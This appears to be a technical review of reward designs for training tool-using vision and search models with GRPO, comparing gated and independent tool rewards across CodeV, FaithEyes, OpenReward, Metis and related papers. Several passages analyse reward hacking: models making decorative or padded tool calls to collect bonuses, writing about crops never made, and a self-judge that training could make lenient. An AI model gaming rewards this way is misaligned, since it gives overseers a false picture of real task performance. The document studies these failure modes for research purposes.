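*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often correct answers came with a relevant crop. It tested two models that had learned to crop images, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*, a set of multiple-choice questions about small objects. GPT-4o judged the crops behind each correct answer, and the answer passed if at least one crop clearly showed an object from the question. DeepEyes passed on 57% of its correct answers and Pixel-Reasoner on 43%.

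This standard is lenient. If the question is whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, a crop of the woman alone passes. The shares are nevertheless much lower on larger images. The table gives the share of correct answers with a relevant crop, calculated from the accuracies and combined scores that Hou and colleagues report. (For DeepEyes on V*, this gives 59% instead of 57%.)

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
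|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 59% | 34% | 10% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 43% | 29% | 11% |
| Thyme | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| CodeV | 80% | 44% | 19% |

On the largest images, the measure may miss some crops that contain the target, because the target can still be too small for GPT-4o to recognize. In one trajectory that Hou and colleagues class as unfaithful, the model has to say where a person is standing relative to a recycling bin. Its first crop misses the bin, and its second covers 73% of the image, so it barely enlarges anything.

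The gated bonus can't be the only cause of low scores. Thyme was trained without a tool reward, and it scores lowest because it calls a tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts. It often writes about a cropped image without having made one.

A smaller bonus than the one in DeepEyes has the same weakness. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that came with a tool call. The bonus changed how the models called the tool, but training still did more to reduce the harm from tool calls than to fix the answers the models got wrong without the tool.

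### CodeV scores what each call returns

Hou and colleagues built CodeV to avoid decorative calls. The model writes short Python programs that crop, rotate or otherwise process the image. It first imitates example trajectories and then trains with GRPO on the reward

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\,R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

where $n$ is the number of calls and $r_t$ is the score for call $t$. A 32-billion-parameter model judge sets $r_t$ after looking only at the question and the image that the call produced. It never sees the policy's code or reasoning, so the policy can't raise the score by describing a bad crop well. The judge gives 1 if the image clearly shows at least one object from the question and 0.5 for a partial match. The tool weight is smaller than the answer weight, and the tool score counts whether or not the answer is right.

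The judge's instructions assign a score of 0.25 even to an image that doesn't match the question. If a trajectory without calls gets a tool score of zero, a useless crop earns more than no crop. Even so, the average number of calls fell during training while the answer and tool scores rose.

Hou and colleagues also trained a version of the same imitation-trained model on the answer reward alone, and it drifted towards reasoning in text without tools. CodeV averaged 2.2 points higher than this version on perception tests and 3.0 points higher on reasoning tests. Better crops probably don't explain the reasoning gain, because the tool reward stays close to zero on tasks that don't require a visual search. Most of the reasoning gain comes from two of the six tests, MMMU and MathVision.

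A relevant crop also doesn't prove that the model used it. To test this, Hou and colleagues replaced the images the tools returned with a blank image, noise, an unrelated crop or nothing. CodeV's later tool calls changed in 24% to 51% of cases, compared with at most 0.5% for DeepEyes. But CodeV's final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, even though it usually crops the right object. When the answer doesn't depend on the crop, a tool reward can greatly improve the crops and still add little accuracy.

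### FaithEyes judges its own crops

In CodeV, the judge's verdict affects only the reward. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) also show the verdict to the model while it works. They first tried this on DeepEyes and Thyme without retraining, using verdicts from a 235-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on V* rose by 1.9 and 3.1 points, but DeepEyes lost 2.3 points on HR-Bench 8K. They concluded that a model has to learn to judge images and to use the verdicts together.

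FaithEyes, released in July 2026, uses the same model as both a main agent and a subagent. The main agent reads the question and writes code to process the image. The subagent gets a different prompt and sees only the question and the processed image. It labels the processed image helpful or unhelpful and gives a short reason.

The program always passes the verdict to the main agent, but it discards the image if it isn't helpful. For example, if the verdict is that a crop shows a wall instead of the mailbox, the main agent can crop again or go back to the original image. Discarding the image also saves computation, since crops of large images take up thousands of tokens.

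The tool reward is the share of calls that worked and helped:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

Suppose the model makes three calls. One crashes, one shows the wrong part of the image and one shows the target. The tool reward is 1/3. If the model had made only the helpful call, the reward would have been 1, and a second helpful call would not have changed it. The formula applies only to trajectories with at least one call, so those without any presumably get zero.

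Wang and colleagues pay this reward whether or not the answer is right, but they still add it to the others:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{consistency}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

The format and consistency terms are 0 or −1 and penalize badly structured output and answers that don't follow from the preceding reasoning. FaithEyes therefore has an independent tool reward, but GRPO receives only the combined total. With a tool-reward weight of 0.2, a perfect crop followed by a wrong answer earns 0.2, while a right answer without any tool call earns 1.

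The small weight has a larger effect than its size suggests because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Suppose all 12 attempts at a question end in wrong answers, and the only difference is that six contain one helpful crop and six contain one call that crashes. With the independent reward, the first six score 0.2 and the others score 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group where half the answers are right. With a gated reward, all 12 score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

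The subagent that acts as judge runs on the policy's own weights, so training could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. When Wang and colleagues replaced the subagent with the stronger 235-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, and the share of correct answers with a helpful image rose by 1.6 to 3.1 points. The self-judge was therefore slightly worse, but there is no sign that it became much more lenient.

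### What FaithEyes gained

Wang and colleagues trained FaithEyes from the same 7-billion-parameter model as DeepEyes and CodeV, and averaged its accuracy over ten runs of each test.

| Test | FaithEyes | CodeV | DeepEyes | PyVision-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 87.4 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 88.7 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 77.8 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 78.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 72.9 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 |
| MathVista | 73.1 | 71.8 | 68.7 | – |
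| MathVerse | 51.0 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 55.8 |
| MathVision | 29.9 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |

FaithEyes beats CodeV by 1.3 to 2.6 points on five of the six tests. PyVision-Image, which was trained on a broader mix of data, beats FaithEyes on four of the five tests they share.

The effect on the crops was much larger. To separate the effects of the verdict's two uses, Wang and colleagues trained versions without one or both. They then used the large model to check how many correct answers came with a helpful image. Here they kept the images that the subagent would have discarded, so filtering could not inflate the result.

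| Version | Accuracy, perception | Helpful image, V* | Helpful image, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4 | 86.7% | 53.1% |
| Verdicts not shown to the main agent | 77.8 | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| Reward not scaled by helpfulness | 78.1 | 75.5% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1 | 72.2% | 4.6% |

Scaling the reward by helpfulness raised the share of helpful images on HR-Bench 8K from 9.8% to 53.1%, but average perception accuracy by only 1.3 points. This matches CodeV's test with replaced images, where most answers didn't depend on the crop. Showing the verdicts affected accuracy slightly more than scaling the reward did.

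FaithEyes also makes fewer calls, averaging 0.8 to 0.9 per question. Wang and colleagues report that it uses 25% to 54% fewer tokens than CodeV. They count more than three CodeV calls per question on the two HR-Bench sets, but Hou and colleagues found that CodeV made three or more calls on at most 1% of questions. The two groups may have run the model with different settings, so the savings are uncertain.

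### FaithEyes with and without a gate

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a version of FaithEyes that received the tool reward only when its answer was right. The share of its tool calls that failed to run spiked twice, reaching about 18%. The number of calls then fell almost to zero and didn't recover. When the tool reward didn't depend on the answer, failures stayed rare and the model settled at about one call per question.

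They attribute the failures to how the gated reward works on hard questions. If the model can't find the right answer, this reward is the same whether its code works or breaks, so the model has no incentive to keep the code working. The independent reward is always higher for a call that runs and helps than for one that crashes.

A small calculation shows how the gate could also make the model give up its tool. Early in training, a model might answer 60% of questions correctly from the original image but only 50% when it writes code, because its code is still clumsy. (Something like this does happen. Hou and colleagues found that before imitation training, attempts with code were right less often than direct answers.) Suppose 60% of its calls help, at the same rate before right and wrong answers. The average rewards, leaving out the format and consistency terms, are

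$$\text{no tool: } 0.60, \qquad \text{tool, gated: } 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.56, \qquad \text{tool, independent: } 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.62.$$

Under the gated reward, answering directly earns a higher reward, so GRPO gradually trains the model to stop calling the tool. Under the independent reward, calling the tool earns slightly more, which gives the model time to improve its code. But if the code never improved, the model would still have a reason to keep using a tool that lowered its accuracy by ten points.

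The evidence for dropping the gate is a single pair of training curves, and Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the gated version. A model that stops calling tools may lose little accuracy if most answers don't depend on the crops. The result also doesn't hold for every gated reward. Zheng and colleagues trained DeepEyes with a gate, and it zoomed more often as training went on and did slightly better than without the gate. DeepEyes only has to supply the coordinates of a rectangle, which is easier to get right than a program. Its bonus is also larger relative to the answer reward than FaithEyes's 0.2.

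### OpenReward keeps the gate

Hu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with OpenReward, first posted in October 2025. It is the 7-billion-parameter judge that looks things up before it decides which of two long answers is better. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv, or a medical library. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{ans}} > 0]\cdot\lambda R_{\text{tool}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

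Here $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the model picks the right answer of the two and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the model chooses the correct tool and 0 otherwise. Choosing correctly presumably means searching the library that fits the question, such as arXiv for a question about a research method. The total reward is 1.5 for a right answer with tool credit, 1 for a right answer without it, and 0 for any wrong answer.

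OpenReward's tool score is much easier to earn than FaithEyes's, which requires the model to produce an image that shows the target. In OpenReward, the model only has to pick the right library, and the score doesn't depend on whether the search finds anything useful.

Hu and colleagues tested three changes to the reward:

- Without the tool reward, the model searched less and often gave its verdict directly. They call this lazy searching and report a noticeable drop in performance.
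- With the tool weight doubled to 1 and the gate kept in place, the model did about as well as before.
- With the gate removed, so that $R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda R_{\text{tool}}$, the model searched excessively in both training and testing. They attribute this over-searching to the credit that the model still received for tool choices when its verdict was wrong.

The numerical evidence for these findings is limited. The reported average accuracies for the doubled weight are 89.60 and 86.90, apparently for the changed and original rewards respectively. But the main results list the original system at 91.33, the average of 93, 90 and 91 on the three test sets. Weighting the sets by size gives 91.25, so a different averaging method doesn't explain the gap of more than four points between 86.90 and 91.33. The comparison may come from a different training run, so neither 89.60 nor 86.90 can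 safely be compared with 91.33.

They also report that the 2.7-point difference isn't statistically significant. A gap that size on 2,000 test questions normally would be, unless the significance test compared only the three averages.

Hu and colleagues cite training curves as evidence of the over-searching, but they report neither the number of searches nor the accuracy for the ungated version. As with FaithEyes, it is therefore unclear how much the rejected reward would have lowered accuracy. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the gate prevents all reward hacking.

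### Other gated rewards

Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Lucy*, use a stricter gate for a 1.7-billion-parameter search model from August 2025. The reward in its first training stage is

$$R_1 = R_{\text{ans}} \cdot \log(1.001 + R_{\text{ans}}\, b)$$

where $b$ is a weighted sum of scores for working tool calls, correct format, short reasoning, and opening more pages than it runs searches. If the answer is wrong, the whole reward is zero. Dao and colleagues give two reasons for this form. The model shouldn't collect rewards for good behaviour that leads to a wrong answer, and the logarithm keeps the secondary scores from outweighing correctness.

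The formula doesn't fully achieve the second aim. When the output has an invalid structure, $b$ is −0.5 and a right answer earns $\log(0.501)$, or about −0.69, which is less than the zero for a wrong answer. A right answer with $b = 0$ earns only 0.001, so nearly all of the reward for being right depends on the secondary scores. After training, Lucy answered 78.3% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but this figure doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

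A gate is most clearly useful when the bonus grows with the number of calls. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, want their model to keep rewording its queries when a search engine returns nothing useful, so they pay it for effort:

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,n,\; 0.15)\cdot R_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tool calls, and a fully correct answer gives $R_{\text{ans}} = 0.9$. Nong and colleagues multiply the bonus by $R_{\text{ans}}$ because the model could otherwise get the bonus by making 30 pointless calls and then answering at random.

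Even with the gate, the model has an incentive to pad a correct trajectory with extra calls. A right answer gets a reward of about 0.92 after 5 calls and 1.04 after 30. If every attempt in a group is fully correct and none incurs a penalty, this difference alone determines the advantages, and the update favours the longest searches.

*ToolVision* limits such padding by deducting 0.05 for each call beyond the sixth. Its gated bonus also requires every call in the trajectory to run successfully. But a failed call before a wrong answer brings no extra penalty unless it comes after the sixth call, so the problem Wang and colleagues describe on hard questions could still arise.

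Other developers penalize bad calls. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a model judge reads the question and the input to each call, then decides whether a competent model would need the tool. Every unnecessary call lowers the reward, even if the answer is right. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the model has no reason to make calls just to collect one. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) tests a penalty of 0.5 for using the tool and then answering wrongly. This is stricter than a gate because it penalizes even a perfect crop if the model misreads it.

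### Why the two experiments may disagree

One possible explanation is that the two tool scores respond differently to extra calls. This is an inference that neither group has tested. In FaithEyes, one helpful call already gets the full tool reward, and a useless second call halves it. In OpenReward, another search of an approved library may raise the score, or at least doesn't lower it. An independent reward would then lead to over-searching in OpenReward but not in FaithEyes.

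When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the tool reward from 0.1 to 0.8, the model still made about one call per question, which fits this explanation. But accuracy fell at the higher weights, most sharply on reasoning tests, so a strong independent reward can lower accuracy without causing more calls.

Hu and colleagues don't state how they combine the scores when a trajectory contains several searches. They give the ungated reward a range of −0.5 to 1.5, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the tool score must lie between −1 and 1. Credit therefore probably doesn't add up from call to call. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, in which five searches earn five times as much as one. The tool score's lower limit of −1 conflicts with their statement that an incorrect choice scores 0.

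However, capping the tool reward doesn't prevent excessive calls if extra calls can't lower it. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with a large set of tools and tested several tool rewards, all limited to the range from −1 to 1. The questions need 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33 when extra calls carried no penalty. With an F1 score as the reward, which falls with each unneeded call, the model stayed within 0.1 of the required number. These tool rewards did not depend on a correct final answer, so a tool reward can limit the number of calls without being gated on correctness.

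The table lists the cases with an independent tool reward, including the version of ToolsRL whose first stage scored only the best image in a trajectory.

| System | Tool score | Does a useless extra call lower it? | Calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEyes | Share of helpful calls | Yes | About one per question |
| CodeV | Average score per call | Usually | Fell |
| Chemistry model, F1 | Match with the required calls | Yes | Close to the number needed |
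| Chemistry model, no penalty for extras | Required calls made | No | About six times the number needed |
| ToolsRL, global score only | Best image | No | Many redundant calls |
| OpenReward without the gate | Correct choice of tool | Not stated | Excessive |

In the five cases where the scoring rule is known, models called tools too often only when the rule did not penalize extra calls. The systems differ in many other ways, but Dariani and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on the same task, so their result is the most informative.

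The explanation leaves open why the gate stopped the over-searching in OpenReward. The model chooses between two answers, so it is right half the time even if it guesses, and about 91% of the time after training. A gated reward therefore still gives the tool credit in at least half of all trajectories. If extra searches carry no penalty, the gated version should over-search too, only less strongly. Perhaps the extra searches also lowered accuracy. With the gate, the model loses up to 1.5 points of reward when it changes a right verdict to a wrong one, compared with 1 point without the gate. This would discourage searches that lead it to the wrong verdict.

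The difference in tools could also explain part of the disagreement. FaithEyes writes programs that can crash, so it needs a reward on hard questions to keep writing ones that run. OpenReward's search queries almost always return something, so rewarding valid calls before a wrong verdict helps it little.

An experiment with four versions of the same model could separate these explanations. Two versions would receive a tool reward for the share of helpful calls, one with a gate and one without. The other two would receive credit for calling any approved tool, one with a gate and one without. The reward weight, training data and tools would stay the same, and the researchers would report accuracy, failed calls and the number of calls for every version. If the missing gate causes over-searching, both ungated versions should search too much. If the shape of the score causes it, only the ungated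 version that gets credit for calling approved tools should search more than it needs to, while the ungated version rewarded for helpful calls should not.

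## Metis: keeping two scores apart within one stage

FaithEyes and OpenReward both add their tool score to the answer reward before GRPO computes an advantage. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead compute one advantage for accuracy and another for tool use, and combine them only in the final training loss. They call this method hierarchical decoupled policy optimization (HDPO). At Alibaba, they used it to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model published in April 2026. Metis can run Python code, search the web for text, and search by image.

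HDPO's tool score rewards few calls, not good calls:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T+1} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T$ is the number of tool calls. A right answer scores 1 with no calls, 0.5 after one call and 0.25 after three. A precise crop and a useless one each count as one call, so the score rewards making fewer calls, not tool quality. Metis therefore tests whether to compute separate advantages for the two scores, but not whether to reward good calls separately.

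### Why a small weight fades

The usual way to discourage needless calls is to add an economy score to the accuracy reward: $R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{tool}}$. Yan and colleagues argue that no weight $\alpha$ works well. A large one makes the model avoid calls it needs, while a small one has almost no effect. Their argument for the second claim starts from the variance of the sum within a group:

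$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma_{\text{acc}}^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2 + 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}}, R_{\text{tool}})$$

GRPO divides by the square root of this variance. With $\tilde R$ for a score minus its group average, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{\tilde R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha \tilde R_{\text{tool}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{acc}}^2 + 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}}, R_{\text{tool}}) + \alpha^2\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}} \;\approx\; \frac{\tilde R_{\text{acc}}}{\sigma_{\text{acc}}} + O(\alpha)$$

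As $\alpha$ shrinks, the denominator approaches $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ and the tool term in the numerator approaches zero. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the tool score's effective weight is about $\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{tool}}/\sigma_{\text{acc}}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\sigma_{\text{tool}} = 0.2$ and $\sigma_{\text{acc}} = 0.5$, that weight is only 0.04. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect for two scores unrelated to tools. In its experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its peak accuracy when the scores were normalized separately, but peaked early and declined when they were summed before normalization.

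The formula doesn't prove that a sum must fail, because a developer can raise $\alpha$ to offset the ratio of the two spreads. That ratio varies between questions, though, so no single $\alpha$ suits them all. The approximation also fails when every attempt is right, because $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ is then zero. In that case $\alpha$ cancels out, as FaithEyes's small weight does when every attempt is wrong. Even a tiny penalty therefore has its full effect on questions that the model always answers correctly, although Yan and colleagues say that a mild penalty can't curb needless calls on simpler tasks.

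Adding scores before normalization also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gives a simple example with two attempts and two scores, each 0 or 1. The better attempt meets one goal if the totals are 0 and 1, and both goals if they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference between the totals. (The paper reports ±0.71 because it uses $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation.) Normalizing each score before adding gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second.

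### Comparing correct attempts with one another

HDPO computes the accuracy advantage over the whole group, as usual, but compares tool scores only among the correct attempts. The table shows an example with four attempts that all have the same formatting score.

| Attempt | Accuracy advantage | Tool score | Tool advantage over all four | Tool advantage in HDPO | Weighted total in HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
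| Right, 0 calls | +1 | 1 | +1.68 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Right, 3 calls | +1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −1 | +0.85 |
| Wrong, 0 calls | −1 | 0 | −0.76 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, 2 calls | −1 | 0 | −0.76 | 0 | −1 |

The two zeros pull the average tool score over all four attempts down to 0.31, so the wasteful correct attempt is barely below average. With two more wrong attempts in the group, its tool advantage would be +0.11. Among the correct attempts alone, the average is 0.625 and the wasteful attempt has a tool advantage of −1. If a question can't be answered without a particular call, every correct attempt contains that call, so HDPO doesn't penalize it. If fewer than two attempts are correct, all tool advantages are zero.

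The loss then adds the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(A_{\text{acc}}) + 0.15\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(A_{\text{tool}})$$

Until the cap on updates takes effect, this is the same as training on the weighted total in the last column.

In this group, a plain sum would give almost the same advantages. With accuracy scored as 1 or 0, the same tool scores and $\alpha = 0.23$, GRPO on the sum gives +1.14, +0.84, −0.99 and −0.99. But if all four attempts are right, two without calls and two with three calls, the plain sum gives advantages of ±1 based on economy alone, while HDPO limits them to ±0.15, so the economy score's influence is steadier from question to question under HDPO.

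This steadiness can exaggerate small differences between attempts. If the two correct attempts made three and four calls, HDPO would still give them tool advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one had made no calls. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that dividing by a small spread amplifies the noise in a GRPO update.

Yan and colleagues also claim that HDPO creates a curriculum without a schedule, because few groups contain two correct attempts early in training, so the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to use tools sparingly. Their training data makes this doubtful. They kept only questions with both right and wrong answers among eight trial attempts, and then trained with 16 attempts per question. Even if the model answers a question correctly only one time in eight, 61% of groups contain at least two correct attempts, so the score for sparing tool use affects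 training almost from the start.

### Are the two signals orthogonal?

Yan and colleagues call the two learning signals "orthogonal" and say that separating them removes the interference between accuracy and economy. This is true in the narrow sense that the two sets of advantages in a group are uncorrelated, because all correct attempts have the same accuracy advantage (if their formatting scores match) and their tool advantages sum to zero. In the table, the products of each attempt's accuracy advantage and HDPO tool advantage sum to $1 - 1 + 0 + 0 = 0$.

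Comparing only correct attempts produces this result; separate normalization alone does not. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for the correlations that can remain after separate normalization.

Uncorrelated advantages don't guarantee orthogonal updates. Both losses change the same weights, and for any one attempt, each moves them forward or backward along the direction that makes that attempt more likely. For the correct attempt with three calls, the accuracy loss pushes forward with strength 1 and the tool loss pushes backward with strength 0.15. Over a whole group, whether the two updates are orthogonal depends on how the directions for the different attempts relate to each other, and Yan and colleagues don't measure the angle between the updates.

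The two goals still compete. Suppose half of a large group of attempts make one call and are right 85% of the time, and the other half make none and are right 75% of the time. On average, the accuracy advantage favours calling by 0.25, and the weighted tool advantage favours not calling by 0.24. Training therefore only slightly favours calling a tool that adds ten percentage points of accuracy, and the model gradually stops calling one that adds five.

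The pressure against tool calls is stronger when almost every attempt uses a tool. If all 16 attempts are correct and all but one make a single call, the attempt without a call gets a tool advantage of +3.9. This could help explain why HDPO reduces very frequent tool use so sharply.

### What Metis achieved

Yan and colleagues taught the model to imitate example trajectories, then trained it with HDPO on about 5,000 questions. They tested three weights for the tool loss, along with a version that learned from accuracy alone.

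| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CharXiv, reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy only | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, tool weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, tool weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, tool weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

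With a weight of 0.15, HDPO beat accuracy-only training by 1.1 to 3.1 points. This suggests that a model can learn to use tools sparingly without losing accuracy. The result doesn't show that the scores need separate advantages, because no version was trained on their sum. Yan and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose the weight, and on V* the other two weights did worse than accuracy-only training. Raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five tests, so the two goals still conflict.

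Metis beats the earlier tool-using models in the paper's comparison on both HR-Bench sets, but part of its lead comes from a newer base model. Before Metis training, the base model already scores 78.9 on HR-Bench 4K, compared with 73.2 for DeepEyes. On five mathematics and logic tests, Metis raises the base model's average score from 59.4 to 66.9. Most of that gain comes from WeMath, where the score rises by 26.4 points, compared with an average of 2.8 points on the other four tests.

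The best-known result is a fall in tool use from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with HDPO. Yan and colleagues don't say which test these figures come from, and they give no call rates for the versions in the table. Other parts of their method also discourage calls. They instructed the model in the system prompt to minimize unnecessary tool use, and removed imitation examples that the base model could always solve without tools. If the 98% model had the same prompt and examples, the economy score is the likely cause of the difference.

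If the 2% rate holds for a given test, access to tools can account for at most two points of accuracy. Metis scores 7.4 points above its base on HR-Bench 8K, so most of that gain would have to come from better direct answers. This would contradict Yan and colleagues' explanation that Metis does well on high-resolution images because it has learned to use cropping and search effectively.

Other work suggests that the number of calls is a poor measure of good tool use. *ReTool-Video* (2026) found that accuracy correlated more strongly with the share of calls that succeeded than with the number of calls. *Toolcompass* (2026) presents two app-based tasks where a model trained with another method, MatchTIR, avoided exploratory calls and stopped before taking the required final actions.

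### Normalizing every reward separately

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA had published the more general method, GDPO, in January 2026. It normalizes each score within the group, adds the results with weights, and normalizes the total again across the whole training batch. For two scores, the total before the last step is

$$A = w_1\frac{\tilde R_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\frac{\tilde R_2}{\sigma_2}$$

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more scores. Unlike HDPO, GDPO compares each score across all attempts, including incorrect ones.

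In the tool-calling experiment, one score checked the output format and the other compared the calls with reference calls. Over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, while a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% and 39.2%. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did not help, and the smaller model then never produced the correct format. These results support normalizing the two scores separately, but neither score rewards a final answer.

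Liu and colleagues overstate how much information GDPO keeps. They describe three attempts that score 1, 1, 0 on one goal and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. GRPO gives all three attempts an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues say that GDPO does not. With equal weights, however, GDPO's advantages are +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 for the first goal and −0.71, −0.71, +1.41 for the second, which add up to zero for each attempt. If one goal is a good search and the other a right answer, GDPO can't distinguish these attempts either unless the weights differ.

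Separate normalization also doesn't stop a model from pursuing the easier goal. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers and for keeping responses within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving the length reward only for right answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Making no tool calls is also an easy goal, which supports HDPO's rule of rewarding fewer tool calls only when the answer is right.

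*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports less success with separate normalization. None of its four variants beat a single reward whose secondary terms depended on a correct answer. It concludes that normalizing every score dilutes the signal for correctness. The logs are weak evidence, since one of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory.

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that Yan and colleagues leave out. Yue and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find suitable tools in a library of about 50,000 and call them. They scored the format of each step, whether the model's plan followed the dependencies between tools, and the whole trajectory. The plan score counts only to the extent that the final answer is good. They normalized the three scores separately, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and also trained a version on the sum of the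 scores.

| Training | ToolBench, tasks solved | API-Bank, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.9% | 20% |
| Scores summed before normalization | 47.0% | 14% |
| Scores normalized separately | 49.7% | 24% |
| Separately, plan score not gated | 40.6% | 20% |

Separate normalization did better on both tests, but the evidence is weak. API-Bank has only 50 tasks in this evaluation, so the ten-point gap is a difference of five tasks, and the 2.6-point gap on ToolBench could be due to chance. The summed version also found more of the reference tools on ToolBench (46.5% against 42.5%), although it solved fewer tasks. Removing the gate on the plan score lowered the ToolBench result by 9.1 points, more than three times the drop from summing the scores. Yue and colleagues attribute this to plans that are consistent but omit tools the task needs.

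ParaAgent doesn't fully separate the tool-use reward from the answer reward either. Its trajectory score is a grade for the answer plus the share of reference tools that the model found and called, so the two are combined before any normalization.

### Rewarding the decision to call

A developer can check whether tool calls help instead of counting them. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a call as useful if it raises the chance of a correct final answer. Measuring this for every call in training would take many extra attempts, so two systems estimate the need for a tool once per question, before reinforcement learning begins.

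Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with text and image search. They first had the base model try each training question eight times without tools. If every attempt failed, they labelled the question as requiring a tool, and otherwise as tool-free. About 34% of the 6,549 questions were tool-free. The reward is then

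$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{behaviour}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model calls a tool on a tool-required question or answers a tool-free one directly, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the final answer. GRPO receives only the sum of the rewards, although the paper calls this one "decoupled".

The table averages the paper's results across its five tests. The penalty comes from an earlier system, MMSearch-R1, and reduces the answer reward by 10% whenever the model calls a tool.

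| Reward for the decision to call | Accuracy | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Match the label, weight 0.2 | 52.8% | 89% |
| Match the label, weight 0.3 | 49.5% | 89% |
| None | 52.6% | 100% |
| Bonus for any call | 48.8% | 100% |
| Penalty for any call | 47.7% | 82% |

Matching the labels reduced the share of questions with a tool call by 11 points and left average accuracy almost unchanged. Yan, Wang and colleagues conclude that penalties make a model avoid searches it needs, and the last row is consistent with this. But some of the differences may be noise between training runs. Once every attempt calls a tool, they all receive the same bonus for calling, so the bonus has no effect on GRPO's advantages. The version with that bonus and the version with no behaviour reward should therefore have learned much the same thing, yet their accuracies differ by 3.8 points.

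The labels are also imperfect, because repeated failure without a tool doesn't mean that a tool would help. In a check of 200 questions labelled as tool-required, 78.5% needed outside knowledge.

*ToolVision* tests both conditions before it sets its gated bonus. The model first answers each question 16 times without tools. If it is right at most eight times, it tries eight more times with optional tools. The question gets the full bonus if at least two of these attempts are right after a tool call and at most one is right without a call. If only one attempt is right after a tool call, the question gets the smaller bonus. Questions that the model answered correctly 9 to 15 times without tools stay in the training set without a bonus.

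A second version received a bonus of 0.2 for successful tool use on every question. It did worse on all nine tests, scoring 77.0 on V* compared with 85.9 for the first, and made more pointless calls, such as displaying an unchanged image. With no tool bonus, tool calls fell to zero, whereas in ProMMSearchAgent they rose to almost 100%. They probably differed because search supplied facts the smaller model lacked, while ToolVision's calls required code that could fail.

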